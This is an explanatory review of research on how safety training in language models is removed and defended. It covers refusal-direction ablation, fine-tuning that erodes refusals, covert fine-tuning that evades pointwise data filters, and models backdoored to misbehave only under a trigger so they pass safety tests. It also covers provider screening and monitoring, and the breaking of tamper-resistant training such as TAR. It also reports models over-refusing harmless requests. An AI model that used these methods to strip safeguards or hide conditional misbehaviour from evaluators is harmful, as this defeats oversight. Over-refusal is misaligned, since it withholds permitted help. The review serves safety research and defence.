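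In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. In each, they found a direction in the model's activations that separated harmful requests from harmless ones and controlled refusal. Blocking this direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, while adding it made the model refuse harmless requests too. For example, Gemma refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

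Removing refusals did little other damage. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on the general exam MMLU, down from 79.9%, and Qwen 72B scored 76.5%, down from 77.2%. Scores fell more consistently on a test of truthfulness, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family, perhaps because its questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse. Arditi and colleagues estimated that the computing cost for a model with 70 billion weights was under $5, and they needed no harmful answers to train on.

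Arditi and colleagues' results don't quite show that refusal is one-dimensional. On another set of harmful requests, the altered Llama-2 70B complied with only 4.4% with Meta's default system prompt but 62.9% without it. Qwen 72B complied with about 78% either way. Something in Llama 2 could apparently still produce refusals after the direction was removed. The paper also leaves open what the direction represents, since it could stand for harm or danger and lead to refusal only indirectly.

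#### A richer geometry

*Minionese* (2026) summarises two later studies, both from 2025, that found more structure behind refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions, arranged in a cone, any of which could control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that a model encodes the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so an attack can suppress the refusal while the signal for harm remains. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly reports that the internal signs of harmful content become easier to detect as a harmful answer gets longer.

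*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those for unsafe requests, unclear questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, but steering the model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. Removing a direction left other components of refusal behind. Refusal seems to have a shared core with variations around it, which is more complicated than a single direction but still a small target for removal.

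Fine-tuning might destroy this structure or just stop it from taking effect. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) tracked the cone in Llama 3.1 8B while fine-tuning the model on ten harmful examples. Harmful requests activated the cone less and less, the cone rotated away from its original position, and a growing share of each update fell inside it. Over the same period, the model complied with more harmful requests. Asif and Amiri conclude that general forgetting doesn't adequately explain the loss of refusals. Their measurements show that these changes happened together, but not that the cone's movement caused the model to refuse less.

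Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, found more of the structure intact than Asif and Amiri did. They took a version of Llama 2 that others had fine-tuned on medical text and strengthened the original model's refusal direction in the medical model's weights. This cut the success rate of automatically optimised attack prompts from 31% to 4%, while strengthening the direction measured in the medical model itself cut it only to 25%. The medical model could therefore still respond to the original direction, although the layer where it worked best had shifted. The two results may differ because of the training data, since harmful examples push directly against refusal and medical text doesn't.

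In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) think that harmless fine-tuning leaves the refusal signal in place but lets compliance override it. They measured at each layer how strongly Llama 3.1 8B favoured typical refusal words over typical compliant ones as it began an answer. After fine-tuning on 100 everyday instructions, the refusal signal still rose towards the later layers, but the compliance signal now rose earlier and ended higher.

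Some of their supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal, but that layer feeds almost directly into the output, so copying it would restore most of the preference whatever had caused its loss. Starting the answer with refusal words cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in their most heavily safety-trained version, but Qi and colleagues had shown that this also works on base models with no safety training. The recovery experiments are more persuasive. Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. A model that had lost all trace of its refusals would probably need more safety examples.

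### Forgetting and conflict

Neural networks often get worse at old tasks when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens in fine-tuning, but when Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless instructions, they found that refusals and general ability didn't decline together.

| Fine-tuning on harmless data | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | MMLU score |
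|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| Low-rank, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| Low-rank, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Full fine-tuning on 100 examples removed most refusals and lowered the exam score by almost 14 points, a substantial loss of ability. Low-rank fine-tuning on 5,000 examples removed many refusals but lowered the score by only about three points. A model can therefore lose refusals while keeping nearly all its other abilities. Anyone who attributes this to forgetting has to explain why refusals are so much more fragile than other abilities.

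One explanation is that some training examples conflict with refusal, because the gradient that makes the new answers more likely also makes refusals less likely. Guo and colleagues tested this by selecting the harmless examples whose gradients least resembled those from harmful training. If conflict were the main cause, these examples should have been fairly safe to train on. But the fine-tuned model still gave unsafe answers to 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. Examples chosen by a second method gave 66.7%, and in the most heavily safety-trained version of the model they did slightly more damage than random ones. Conflict worsens the loss of refusals but isn't necessary for it, so a company that screened out the most conflicting examples would still have an unsafe model.

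#### Similar data

Refusals may also break more easily when the examples used to teach them resemble the later training data. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. Companies rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers trained their own versions of Llama 2 from the base model. For each later task, they used either the 5,000 safety examples most similar to it or the 5,000 least similar. They judged similarity by the activations that the examples produced in a model without safety training.

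Similarity had a real but modest effect. After training on Alpaca, the 7-billion-weight model gave unsafe answers to 44.7% of requests if its safety data had been similar to Alpaca and 39.7% if it had been dissimilar. Both versions had started at about 7%, so similarity accounted for five points of a rise of more than 30. The gap was wider for the 13-billion-weight model after training on conversation summaries (80.3% against 70.0%). But after training on explicitly harmful examples, the smaller model gave fewer unsafe answers if its safety data had been similar (67.0% against 69.7%).

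The amount of safety data made at least as much difference. Using all 7,774 examples lowered the smaller model's rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca to 32.3%, below the rate with either selection of 5,000. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that companies keep their safety data private and steer each customer towards a model whose safety data differs from the customer's own data. On these figures, that would reduce accidental damage somewhat but do little against a deliberate attack.

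#### Why unrelated training drifts into refusals

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, object that similarity doesn't explain why tasks that look alike can have very different effects on safety. They offer a theory based on the shape of the loss. Suppose refusals are sensitive to changes in only a few directions among billions of weights. A gradient for mathematics tutoring should then be almost perpendicular to those directions, and moving along it ought to be safe. The trouble is that the gradient changes as the weights move. If *g* is the gradient at the start and *t* is training time, the weights after a short time have moved by approximately

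$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

Even if the first term avoids the sensitive directions entirely, the second, which describes how the path bends, can point into them. Movement into those directions then grows as *t*², and the damage to refusals grows as the square of that movement, or *t*⁴. Early in training, doubling the time would multiply the damage by 16. This could make a smooth process look like a sudden collapse, and a defence that checks only whether the first update looks safe would miss the damage.

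Springer and colleagues prove that fine-tuning must damage refusals if three conditions hold: refusals are sensitive to weight changes in only a few directions, the first update nearly avoids those directions, and the training path bends towards them strongly enough. Their experiments support the first condition. A score for how far the weights had moved in the sensitive directions also mostly separated dangerous datasets from safer ones after full fine-tuning, but it did not work well for low-rank fine-tuning. These experiments do not test the fourth-power law itself. The law also doesn't obviously fit Qi and colleagues' finding that most of the accidental damage came in the first ten steps, which looks more like a direct effect on the opening tokens than a slow bend towards the sensitive directions.

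Of the three explanations, the shallow account has the strongest experimental support, because the outcome changed greatly depending on which tokens fine-tuning could shift. The internal studies help explain why such a small change is enough to remove refusals, and why a few examples can restore them after accidental damage. General forgetting is the weakest explanation for the early loss, but it becomes important when people fine-tune all of a model's weights for a long time.

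### Willingness and knowledge

All of these accounts are consistent with a distinction between what a model is willing to do and what it knows how to do. According to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), safety training makes harmful output less likely but doesn't remove the model's ability to produce it. An attacker therefore only has to make the model more likely to comply, and doesn't have to teach it chemistry or programming.

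Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measure a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions separately from its knowledge. For willingness, they ask open-ended dangerous questions and count how often the model complies. For knowledge, they use nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that are mostly harmless in themselves. They count the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so they can test even a model that would have refused. Multiplying the compliance rate by the share of correct answers gives a rough estimate of dangerous ability. A model that picks the right option 70% of the time and complies with 5% of dangerous requests would score 0.035. If fine-tuning raised compliance to 95% without changing the model's knowledge, the score would rise to 0.665.

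The safety gap is the difference between a model's scores before and after its safeguards are removed. The gap widened with model size across Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Bigger models know more, so removing their refusals exposes more. The score is crude, since picking the right option is easier than writing correct instructions, and guessing among four options gives 25%. Still, it shows why a low compliance rate at release is a poor guide to what a model could do without its safeguards.

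Knowledge doesn't always survive the removal of refusals. After Guo and colleagues' longest full fine-tuning run, the model scored 28.0% on MMLU, barely above guessing, so it was willing to answer but had become a poor source of information. The low-rank results show that a careful attacker can largely avoid this loss. A small model may also have had little dangerous knowledge to begin with, and removing its refusals doesn't add any.

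The more important exception is when the developer limited the model's knowledge, for example by filtering the pretraining text, because an attacker would then have to teach the model what it lacks. The timing matters because fine-tuning can also bring back abilities that a developer tried to remove after pretraining, as Dombrowski and colleagues point out.

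## Fine-tuning through a company's API

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers keeps the weights, so it can inspect the training data, choose the training method and refuse to run the result. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it relied on inspecting the data. It said it would pass each customer's examples through its public moderation tool and a second system based on GPT-4 to "preserve the default model's safety features". It announced no safety test of the finished model. Two months later, Qi and colleagues published attacks they had run through this service. As far as they knew, the attacks had not triggered any of its safeguards.

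Companies have since added other checks and can now intervene at five points in a fine-tuning job: when they accept the customer, when the data arrives, during training, before they deploy the model, and while people are using it.

### Accepting the customer

An account check can keep out a customer with a history of abuse and may deter one who wants to stay anonymous. It doesn't prevent accidental damage to safety training, because the customers who cause it are honest and would pass the check.

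Restricting access to fine-tuning mostly hurts honest newcomers. In *Allowlist request*, a developer called Dev_Team1 had a dataset ready for a live interview product and asked Google for permission to fine-tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which they understood to be restricted. The reply on Google's forum was to try a sales representative or a different forum. OpenAI has closed its service to newcomers altogether. According to its deprecation schedule, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on May 7, 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. OpenAI did this to wind the service down, but it also means that every remaining customer has a history of using it.

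### Screening the training data

Qi and colleagues tested how well moderation tools available in 2023 detected the 100 harmful examples from their main attack. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. Two other public tools flagged 4% and 6% of the requests, and 17% and 27% of the answers. OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data stopped none of the 100 examples, perhaps because OpenAI had set it to flag much less than its public tool did.

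Better screening was already possible, since GPT-4, which the researchers used as their judge, gave all 100 examples the highest harmfulness score. OpenAI's own screening also used GPT-4, so the weakness was probably in the instructions or the threshold rather than in the model's ability to recognise harm. The researchers told OpenAI about the results before publishing them, and OpenAI may have tightened the screening afterwards. A stricter threshold would still have missed their ten obedience examples, which GPT-4 also judged harmless.

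A company has to set its threshold for rejecting a dataset high enough to allow for the filter's mistakes. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless example in 200, an honest dataset of 1,000 examples will contain about five flagged ones, and a company that rejected every dataset with a flag would turn away more than 99% of such customers. Providers therefore reject a dataset only when it contains too much flagged content, as *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes. This can let a few harmful examples through. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a 2025 study of jailbreak-tuning, a very small share of harmful data in an otherwise harmless dataset was enough to get past moderation and remove refusals from nearly all the models tested.

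Even with a tolerant threshold, customers complain of false alarms. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, one customer said OpenAI had rejected a clean dataset as an "unsafe training file" without explaining why. Another wrote that OpenAI could block a dataset a month after accepting it. Nobody else in the thread could see the data, so these complaints are better evidence of customers' frustration than of how often OpenAI wrongly rejects a dataset.

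Screening also requires the company to read its customers' data, which may contain trade secrets or personal information. Microsoft, which offers fine-tuning of OpenAI models on its own cloud, tries to limit this intrusion. According to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, an automatic check runs in a private workspace for each customer, in the same region as the customer's other data, and saves only the final result for the model. If the check finds content above a set severity, Microsoft tells the customer which categories failed and doesn't charge for the job.

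### The limit of judging examples one at a time

In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4 on examples that each looked innocuous on their own, yet the resulting model acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time. Dataset inspection, safety tests, and filters on requests and answers all failed to detect the attack. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* that no filter of this kind can be enough, however accurate.

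The reason is that a filter judges examples separately, whereas training combines them. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the filter flags an example *x* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *B* be the set of examples that the filter has to accept so that honest customers can use the service. Then

$$x_1, \ldots, x_m \in B \;\Rightarrow\; f(x_1) = \cdots = f(x_m) = 0$$

whatever the *m* examples teach together. The fine-tuning loss is a sum over the whole dataset, so a pattern spread across many examples can change the model even if no single example contains it. The filter never sees that pattern. Making it stricter would only lead it to reject the same examples when honest customers submit them. A bank has a similar problem if it looks at each cash deposit separately and somebody splits a large sum into many small ones.

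Davies and colleagues showed this on OpenAI's fine-tuning API using only harmless-looking examples. The resulting models answered harmful multiple-choice questions. The attack also evaded a stronger monitoring system that the researchers had built, which detected other fine-tuning attacks. The same limit applies to filters that judge one request at a time during use, because the requests the researchers later sent to the model also looked harmless.

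The questions were multiple-choice, so the demonstration doesn't show how much practical help an attacker could get this way. Screening examples one at a time is still worthwhile against people who upload openly harmful data, and it makes other attackers work harder. But it doesn't justify OpenAI's 2023 promise that screening would preserve the model's safety features.

Davies and colleagues recommend defences that involve checking many examples together. A company could look for patterns across a whole dataset, or across all the jobs from one account. Checking across jobs matters because customers can start from a model they have already fine-tuned, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide and Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models*, so one model may have been trained on several datasets. Broader checks need more access to customers' data and may require the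 company to keep it for longer, which conflicts with privacy terms like Microsoft's.

### Changing the training

The company can also add its own data. Qi and colleagues mixed harmful requests paired with refusals into three of their datasets and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo again. The table gives the harmfulness rates.

| Customer's data | Original model | Fine-tuned, no safe examples | Fine-tuned with safe examples |
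|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 23.0% (100 added) |
| 10 obedience examples | 0% | 87.3% | 13.0% (10 added) |
| Alpaca, a harmless dataset | 5.5% | 31.8% | 22.1% (1,000 added) |

The safe examples helped in every case but never brought the rate back to its original level. With the harmful dataset, the first 50 lowered the rate to 26.4%, and another 50 made little difference. With Alpaca, 250 worked as well as 1,000. Qi and colleagues think some damage remained because OpenAI had aligned the model with reinforcement learning, while their repair used only instruction tuning. The attacks also used as many safe examples as harmful ones, but a company that doesn't know how many harmful examples a dataset contains can't be sure of matching them.

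This method has the advantage that nobody has to identify the harmful examples first. Some newer defences for hosted fine-tuning don't require this either. *Surgery* (2026) assumes that the provider can't separate harmful examples from harmless ones, and *Antibody* (2026) tries to weaken the influence of harmful examples on the weight updates while the model still learns the customer's task. The company could also protect the opening tokens of each answer or begin with very small updates, as described in the previous section.

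This may leave honest customers with a model that learns their task less well or refuses too often, a trade-off that Qi and colleagues didn't measure in detail. Customers may also lose some control over training. In 2023, OpenAI let them choose only the number of epochs. Google Cloud also lets them adjust the learning rate and how many weights the training can change, according to *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. These settings help customers get good results, but a high learning rate tends to do more damage to refusals, so a company that wants to protect refusals may have to limit the learning rates it allows. Even the statistics that a provider reports during training can help someone design attacks on the model, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, but customers use the same statistics to see whether training is working.

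### Testing the finished model

OpenAI now tests every fine-tuned model in 13 categories before the customer can use it. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. The categories include hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm and instructions for illicit acts. None is specific to biological weapons or cyberattacks, which would presumably count as illicit acts. OpenAI's guide doesn't give the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell whether a model with the sort of damage that Alpaca caused in 2023 would pass. Microsoft runs a similar test, using simulated conversations to check for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. Customers can't change Microsoft's thresholds, and they don't pay for the training if the model fails.

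Such a test is well suited to catching accidental damage, but it can give inconsistent results. A customer in the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* had trained GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analysis, and the model failed OpenAI's test. The customer then reran an earlier job that had passed, using the same data and settings, and it failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to stop this happening again.

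Attackers can train a harmful model to pass safety tests. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only under a condition they had chosen. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the standard requests and 63.3% when the condition was met. A tester using a fixed set of questions will miss such a model unless they happen to discover the condition.

#### Auditing the data and the model together

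The training data may contain clues to what the tester should try. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used a language model as an auditor, giving it the dataset and letting it question both the original and the fine-tuned model. The auditor could read individual examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, run safety tests and adapt them to anything suspicious it had found. It then rated the job's risk from 0 to 10.

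They tested this on eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuned models, all trained through OpenAI's API, and audited each one 20 times with each combination of tools. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless audits, the auditor raised the alarm in 56.2% of the audits of attacks when it had all its tools and could examine both the data and the model. The rate fell to 23.1% with only the dataset and 19.4% with only a standard safety test. The auditor caught each attack at least some of the time, including kinds that content moderation and ordinary safety tests miss.

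The false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate. It comes from 100 audits of five harmless models, so each audit accounts for one percentage point. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the full set of tools detected only 6.2%, although a smaller set still detected 45.3%. Some alarms were also arguably correct, because harmless training had weakened the model's refusals and the auditor detected this.

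Even if the auditor's actual false-positive rate were 1%, that would be a lot for a large service. Suppose a company receives 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are attacks. The auditor would catch about 56 attacks and flag about 1,000 honest customers, so only around one flagged job in 19 would be an attack. A company could reasonably use the score to choose jobs for a person to review, but it would lose a lot of customers if it automatically rejected every flagged job. A model's own safeguards can also hinder auditing. Egler and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor because the safeguards on the stronger Claude Opus 4 led it to refuse some of the material it needed to examine.

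### Monitoring use

The fine-tuned model stays on the company's computers, so the company can still act after a harmful model has passed every earlier check. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a process for GPT-5 and later models, in which OpenAI sorts requests by risk and warns an organisation that repeatedly reaches a high level. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access. OpenAI offers supervised fine-tuning only for the older GPT-4.1 family. It doesn't describe this process as covering those models, but it says it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models.

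People who did nothing wrong may be affected, since one user of a business's product can endanger access for the whole business. If the business attaches a stable identifier to each user's requests, OpenAI can block one user instead of the whole business, though it currently has no way to reverse such a block. Some users also wait longer for answers while OpenAI runs extra checks.

### What companies offer in late 2026

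Fine-tuning of closed models is becoming less available, and the models that customers can fine-tune are mostly older or smaller. A November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI offered fine-tuning for the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini when its leading model was GPT-5. Anthropic offered it only for Claude 3 Haiku. Google was the exception and let customers fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the institute listed as Google's best model. Restricting fine-tuning to weaker models limits what an attacker gains by removing their refusals, although it doesn't make those refusals any harder to remove.

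**OpenAI.** OpenAI plans to stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs on January 6, 2027, and to retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tuned versions, on January 14. Tessl, a software company, linked the wind-down of fine-tuning to newer models needing it less.

OpenAI has been expanding a different arrangement, in which it trains specialist models itself and decides who may use them. In August 2026, according to its *Changelog*, OpenAI introduced a cybersecurity model for approved defenders to use in authorised tests, and in October it released a biology model for approved research organisations. These customers get specialised abilities without choosing the training data, so they can't use that data to remove refusals. The arrangement depends on OpenAI approving the right people, and it doesn't help a business that only wants its chatbot to match a house style.

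**Microsoft.** Some of the models OpenAI is retiring will stay available longer on Microsoft's cloud. In February 2026, davevoutila announced that current customers could keep training gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini there (*Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*).

Google Cloud offers supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, which trains a model on comparisons between answers. Its guide to supervised fine-tuning includes an optional evaluation after training, with fluency as the example, but no safety test that the model must pass. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless recorded Google as having safety measures, so part of the difference from OpenAI may be how much each company tells its customers.

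**Anthropic.** Anthropic let customers fine-tune one small model, Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon's cloud (*Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, 2024). AWS described this as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude (*Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, 2024). Anthropic retired the model on April 20, 2026, according to the independent record *Claude Haiku 3*, and it's unclear whether Amazon's customers can still fine-tune it.

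**Hosted open-weight models.** Cloud companies also fine-tune open-weight models for customers who don't want to run their own hardware. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers several sizes of Google's Gemma 4. Microsoft offers Mistral models, and the property company CoStar fine-tuned one for home searches. Under the terms of Microsoft's pay-per-use fine-tuning service, the customer has exclusive use of the resulting model and can delete it at any time, but can't download it. The host can therefore test the model, monitor its use and shut it down, just as OpenAI can with GPT-4.1. These controls can protect customers from accidental damage and make misuse on the host's machines harder, but an attacker can still download the original weights.

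## Training models to resist tampering

Anyone who downloads a model can leave out its external safeguards, so researchers have tried to train models whose built-in safeguards survive fine-tuning. Nobody can make removal impossible, because an attacker with enough money could train an unrestricted model from scratch. Researchers therefore aim to make removal cost more than most attackers would pay.

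Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare claims of tamper resistance to the ratings of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover longer attempts or heavier tools. A claim that a model resists tampering likewise needs to specify the attacks it covers and the attacker's budget, which researchers usually state in fine-tuning steps.

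### Three approaches

Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing" models in 2023. They worked with an older and smaller kind of language model and trained it so that anyone who later fine-tuned it for a harmful task would make little progress. SEAM, a 2025 method for chat models, goes further and tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Suppose *g*ₕ is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and *g*ᵦ the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. An attacker who takes a small step of size η to lower the first loss changes the second by about

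$$\Delta L_{\text{ordinary}} \approx -\eta\; g_b \cdot g_h$$

SEAM trains the model until the attacker's gradient and the gradient of the ordinary loss point in opposing directions, so that a step along the attacker's gradient to reduce the attacker's loss raises the ordinary loss. In a model with only two weights, for example, gradients of (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6) have a dot product of −0.8, so an attacker's step of 0.1 would raise the ordinary loss by about 0.08. Further training by the attacker should keep making the model worse at everything else.

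In representation noising, or RepNoise, Rosati and colleagues (2024) trained a model to push its activations for harmful questions towards random noise at every layer, aiming to remove the information an attacker would need to recover. They reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but acknowledged that larger weight updates could break the defence.

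A third group of methods trains the model against simulated attackers. The best known is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025). Other researchers have retested it more than any other defence, so it's a good case to follow in detail.

### How TAR works

TAR looks for weights θ that do well on two measures at once:

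$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim A}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}}\; L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here *a* is an attack drawn from a set *A*, and *a*(θ) is the weights after that attack. The first term is low if the model is still safe, on average, after an attack from the set, and the second is low if the unattacked model still works well. The two λ values are the weights on these terms. To restrict dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues gave the first term three or four times the weight of the second.

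The retention term combines the ordinary loss on harmless text with the squared distance between the model's activations on that text and those of the model before this training began. Penalizing that distance discourages changes to how the model handles harmless subjects.

Training starts from a model that already has a simple safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, this is a method much like RepNoise, which pushes activations on the forbidden subject towards random patterns. Each round of TAR then has four steps:

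1. The trainer copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy on dangerous material for 64 steps, as an attacker might. A round can include several such attacks.
2. The trainer measures how much the attacked copy has recovered and calculates the gradient of that measure.
3. The trainer calculates a second gradient, for the retention term, from the model without the attack.
4. The trainer adds the two gradients in the chosen proportions, updates the original model and discards the copy.

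In step 2, TAR approximates the gradient by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It can then take the gradient at the attacked copy and apply it directly to the original. The exact gradient would take a great deal of memory and computing, because it would have to account for how a small change in the starting weights would alter all 64 steps of the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds for dangerous knowledge and 100 for refusals.

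#### Choosing what to measure after the attack

Henderson and colleagues trained for the obvious defensive goal of making the attacker's loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to raise the loss sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the loss was low again by the later steps, so the attacker only had to keep training.

They maximised entropy instead, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. With four possible tokens, a model that gives each a probability of 0.25 has the maximum entropy, about 1.39, while one that gives 0.97 to a single token and 0.01 to each of the others has an entropy of about 0.17. A model with maximum entropy on dangerous text is therefore guessing at the next token. With this goal, the simulated attacker eventually failed throughout its 64 steps. For refusals, where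 the aim isn't ignorance, they used a loss that rewards the attacked copy for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

### The reported results

Tamirisa and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge related to dangerous topics but leave out the dangerous details. Random guessing scores 25%, so a perfect defence would keep the model at that score. The method first appeared in a preprint (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), where results were averaged over 28 fine-tuning attacks. The published version used 26 attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other two subjects.

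| Subject | No defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (preprint) | TAR after attack (published) | General knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 31.3% | 35.2% | 12.6 points |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 11.7 points |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 29.5% | 28.6% | 7.5 points |

Four other methods for suppressing this knowledge did far worse, with average biosecurity scores between 61% and 66% after the same attacks. (The second and last columns of results come from the published version.)

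TAR's effectiveness varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. In the published biosecurity results, it defeated 18 of the 26 attacks, keeping the model's score at 30% or below. The other eight raised the score above 40%, and the most successful reached 68%, almost the score of a model with no defence. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that low-rank fine-tuning was among the attacks TAR handled poorly.

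The published version also makes a weaker claim than the preprint. The preprint's abstract said that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and its attacks ran for 1,000 steps by default and sometimes for 5,000. The published abstract says hundreds of steps, and the default in that version is 500. By then Qi and colleagues had retested the method, and the published version thanks several of them for discussions.

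TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five attacks, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Its score for general conversation was 6.3 out of 10, down from 8.1.

### What happened when others repeated the tests

Qi and colleagues retested TAR and RepNoise on the models their developers had released, using only the kinds of attack that each defence was supposed to withstand. When they made small changes to the tests, both defences failed.

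The smallest change was to shuffle the training examples. The original code always presented them in the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues ran three of the original TAR attacks five times each, in a different random order each time. According to the preprint, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised biosecurity accuracy to about 45%. For each attack, the best of the five new runs exceeded 60%. The reported figures were within the very wide range of the new results, so Tamirisa and colleagues had not misreported anything, but they had seen results from only one order.

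Zhang's MIT thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), found the same inconsistency. TAR made a model harder to tamper with than one without safeguards, but the same attack could succeed from one random starting point and fail from another. An attacker can exploit this by retrying from different starting points. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, after five attempts and 89% after ten.

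Qi and colleagues also replaced the developers' training code with a widely used standard version, which made attacks on both defences more reliable. A slight change to the training schedule also made attacks on TAR more reliable. Investigating why, they found that TAR caused enormous gradients in the first few steps of an attack, which probably changed the weights so much that the model stopped learning. This may explain why, in the preprint, the attacker's loss stayed high for 1,000 steps although TAR had trained against attacks of only 64. The attacker's training had broken down early, and running it for longer didn't repair it. An attack that avoided the breakdown recovered most of the knowledge.

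An early TAR model's safeguards failed even without tampering. It scored about 25% on biosecurity questions given as plain text, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's normal chat format and read the model's full answers. A later version fixed this but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

TAR and RepNoise were both supposed to remove information from the model, and Qi and colleagues tested whether they did. If a model has lost its knowledge of a subject, training on something else should not bring it back. But the TAR model recovered most of its biosecurity score after fine-tuning on text whose content the defence was not meant to remove, and RepNoise largely failed after fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples. The information had apparently stayed in the weights, and the defences had only made it harder to reach.

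Their last objection is that an average can hide the attacks that work. Of the 28 attacks in the preprint's biosecurity test, 20 were variations on one approach with the same dataset, and only two used low-rank fine-tuning. If 26 attacks leave a model scoring 25% and two restore it to 70%, the average is 28%, which looks like a success even though an attacker would use one of the two that worked.

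In a March 2026 review of the wider record, Casper and colleagues noted that developers of defences often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, whereas tests by other researchers support resistance to only several hundred steps. Part of this gap may come from the different units, since 300 steps with 32 examples each use 9,600 examples. The units can't explain the whole gap, because the TAR preprint also counted in steps, and Qi and colleagues broke the defence within 1,000 steps.

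### Comparing defences under the same attacks

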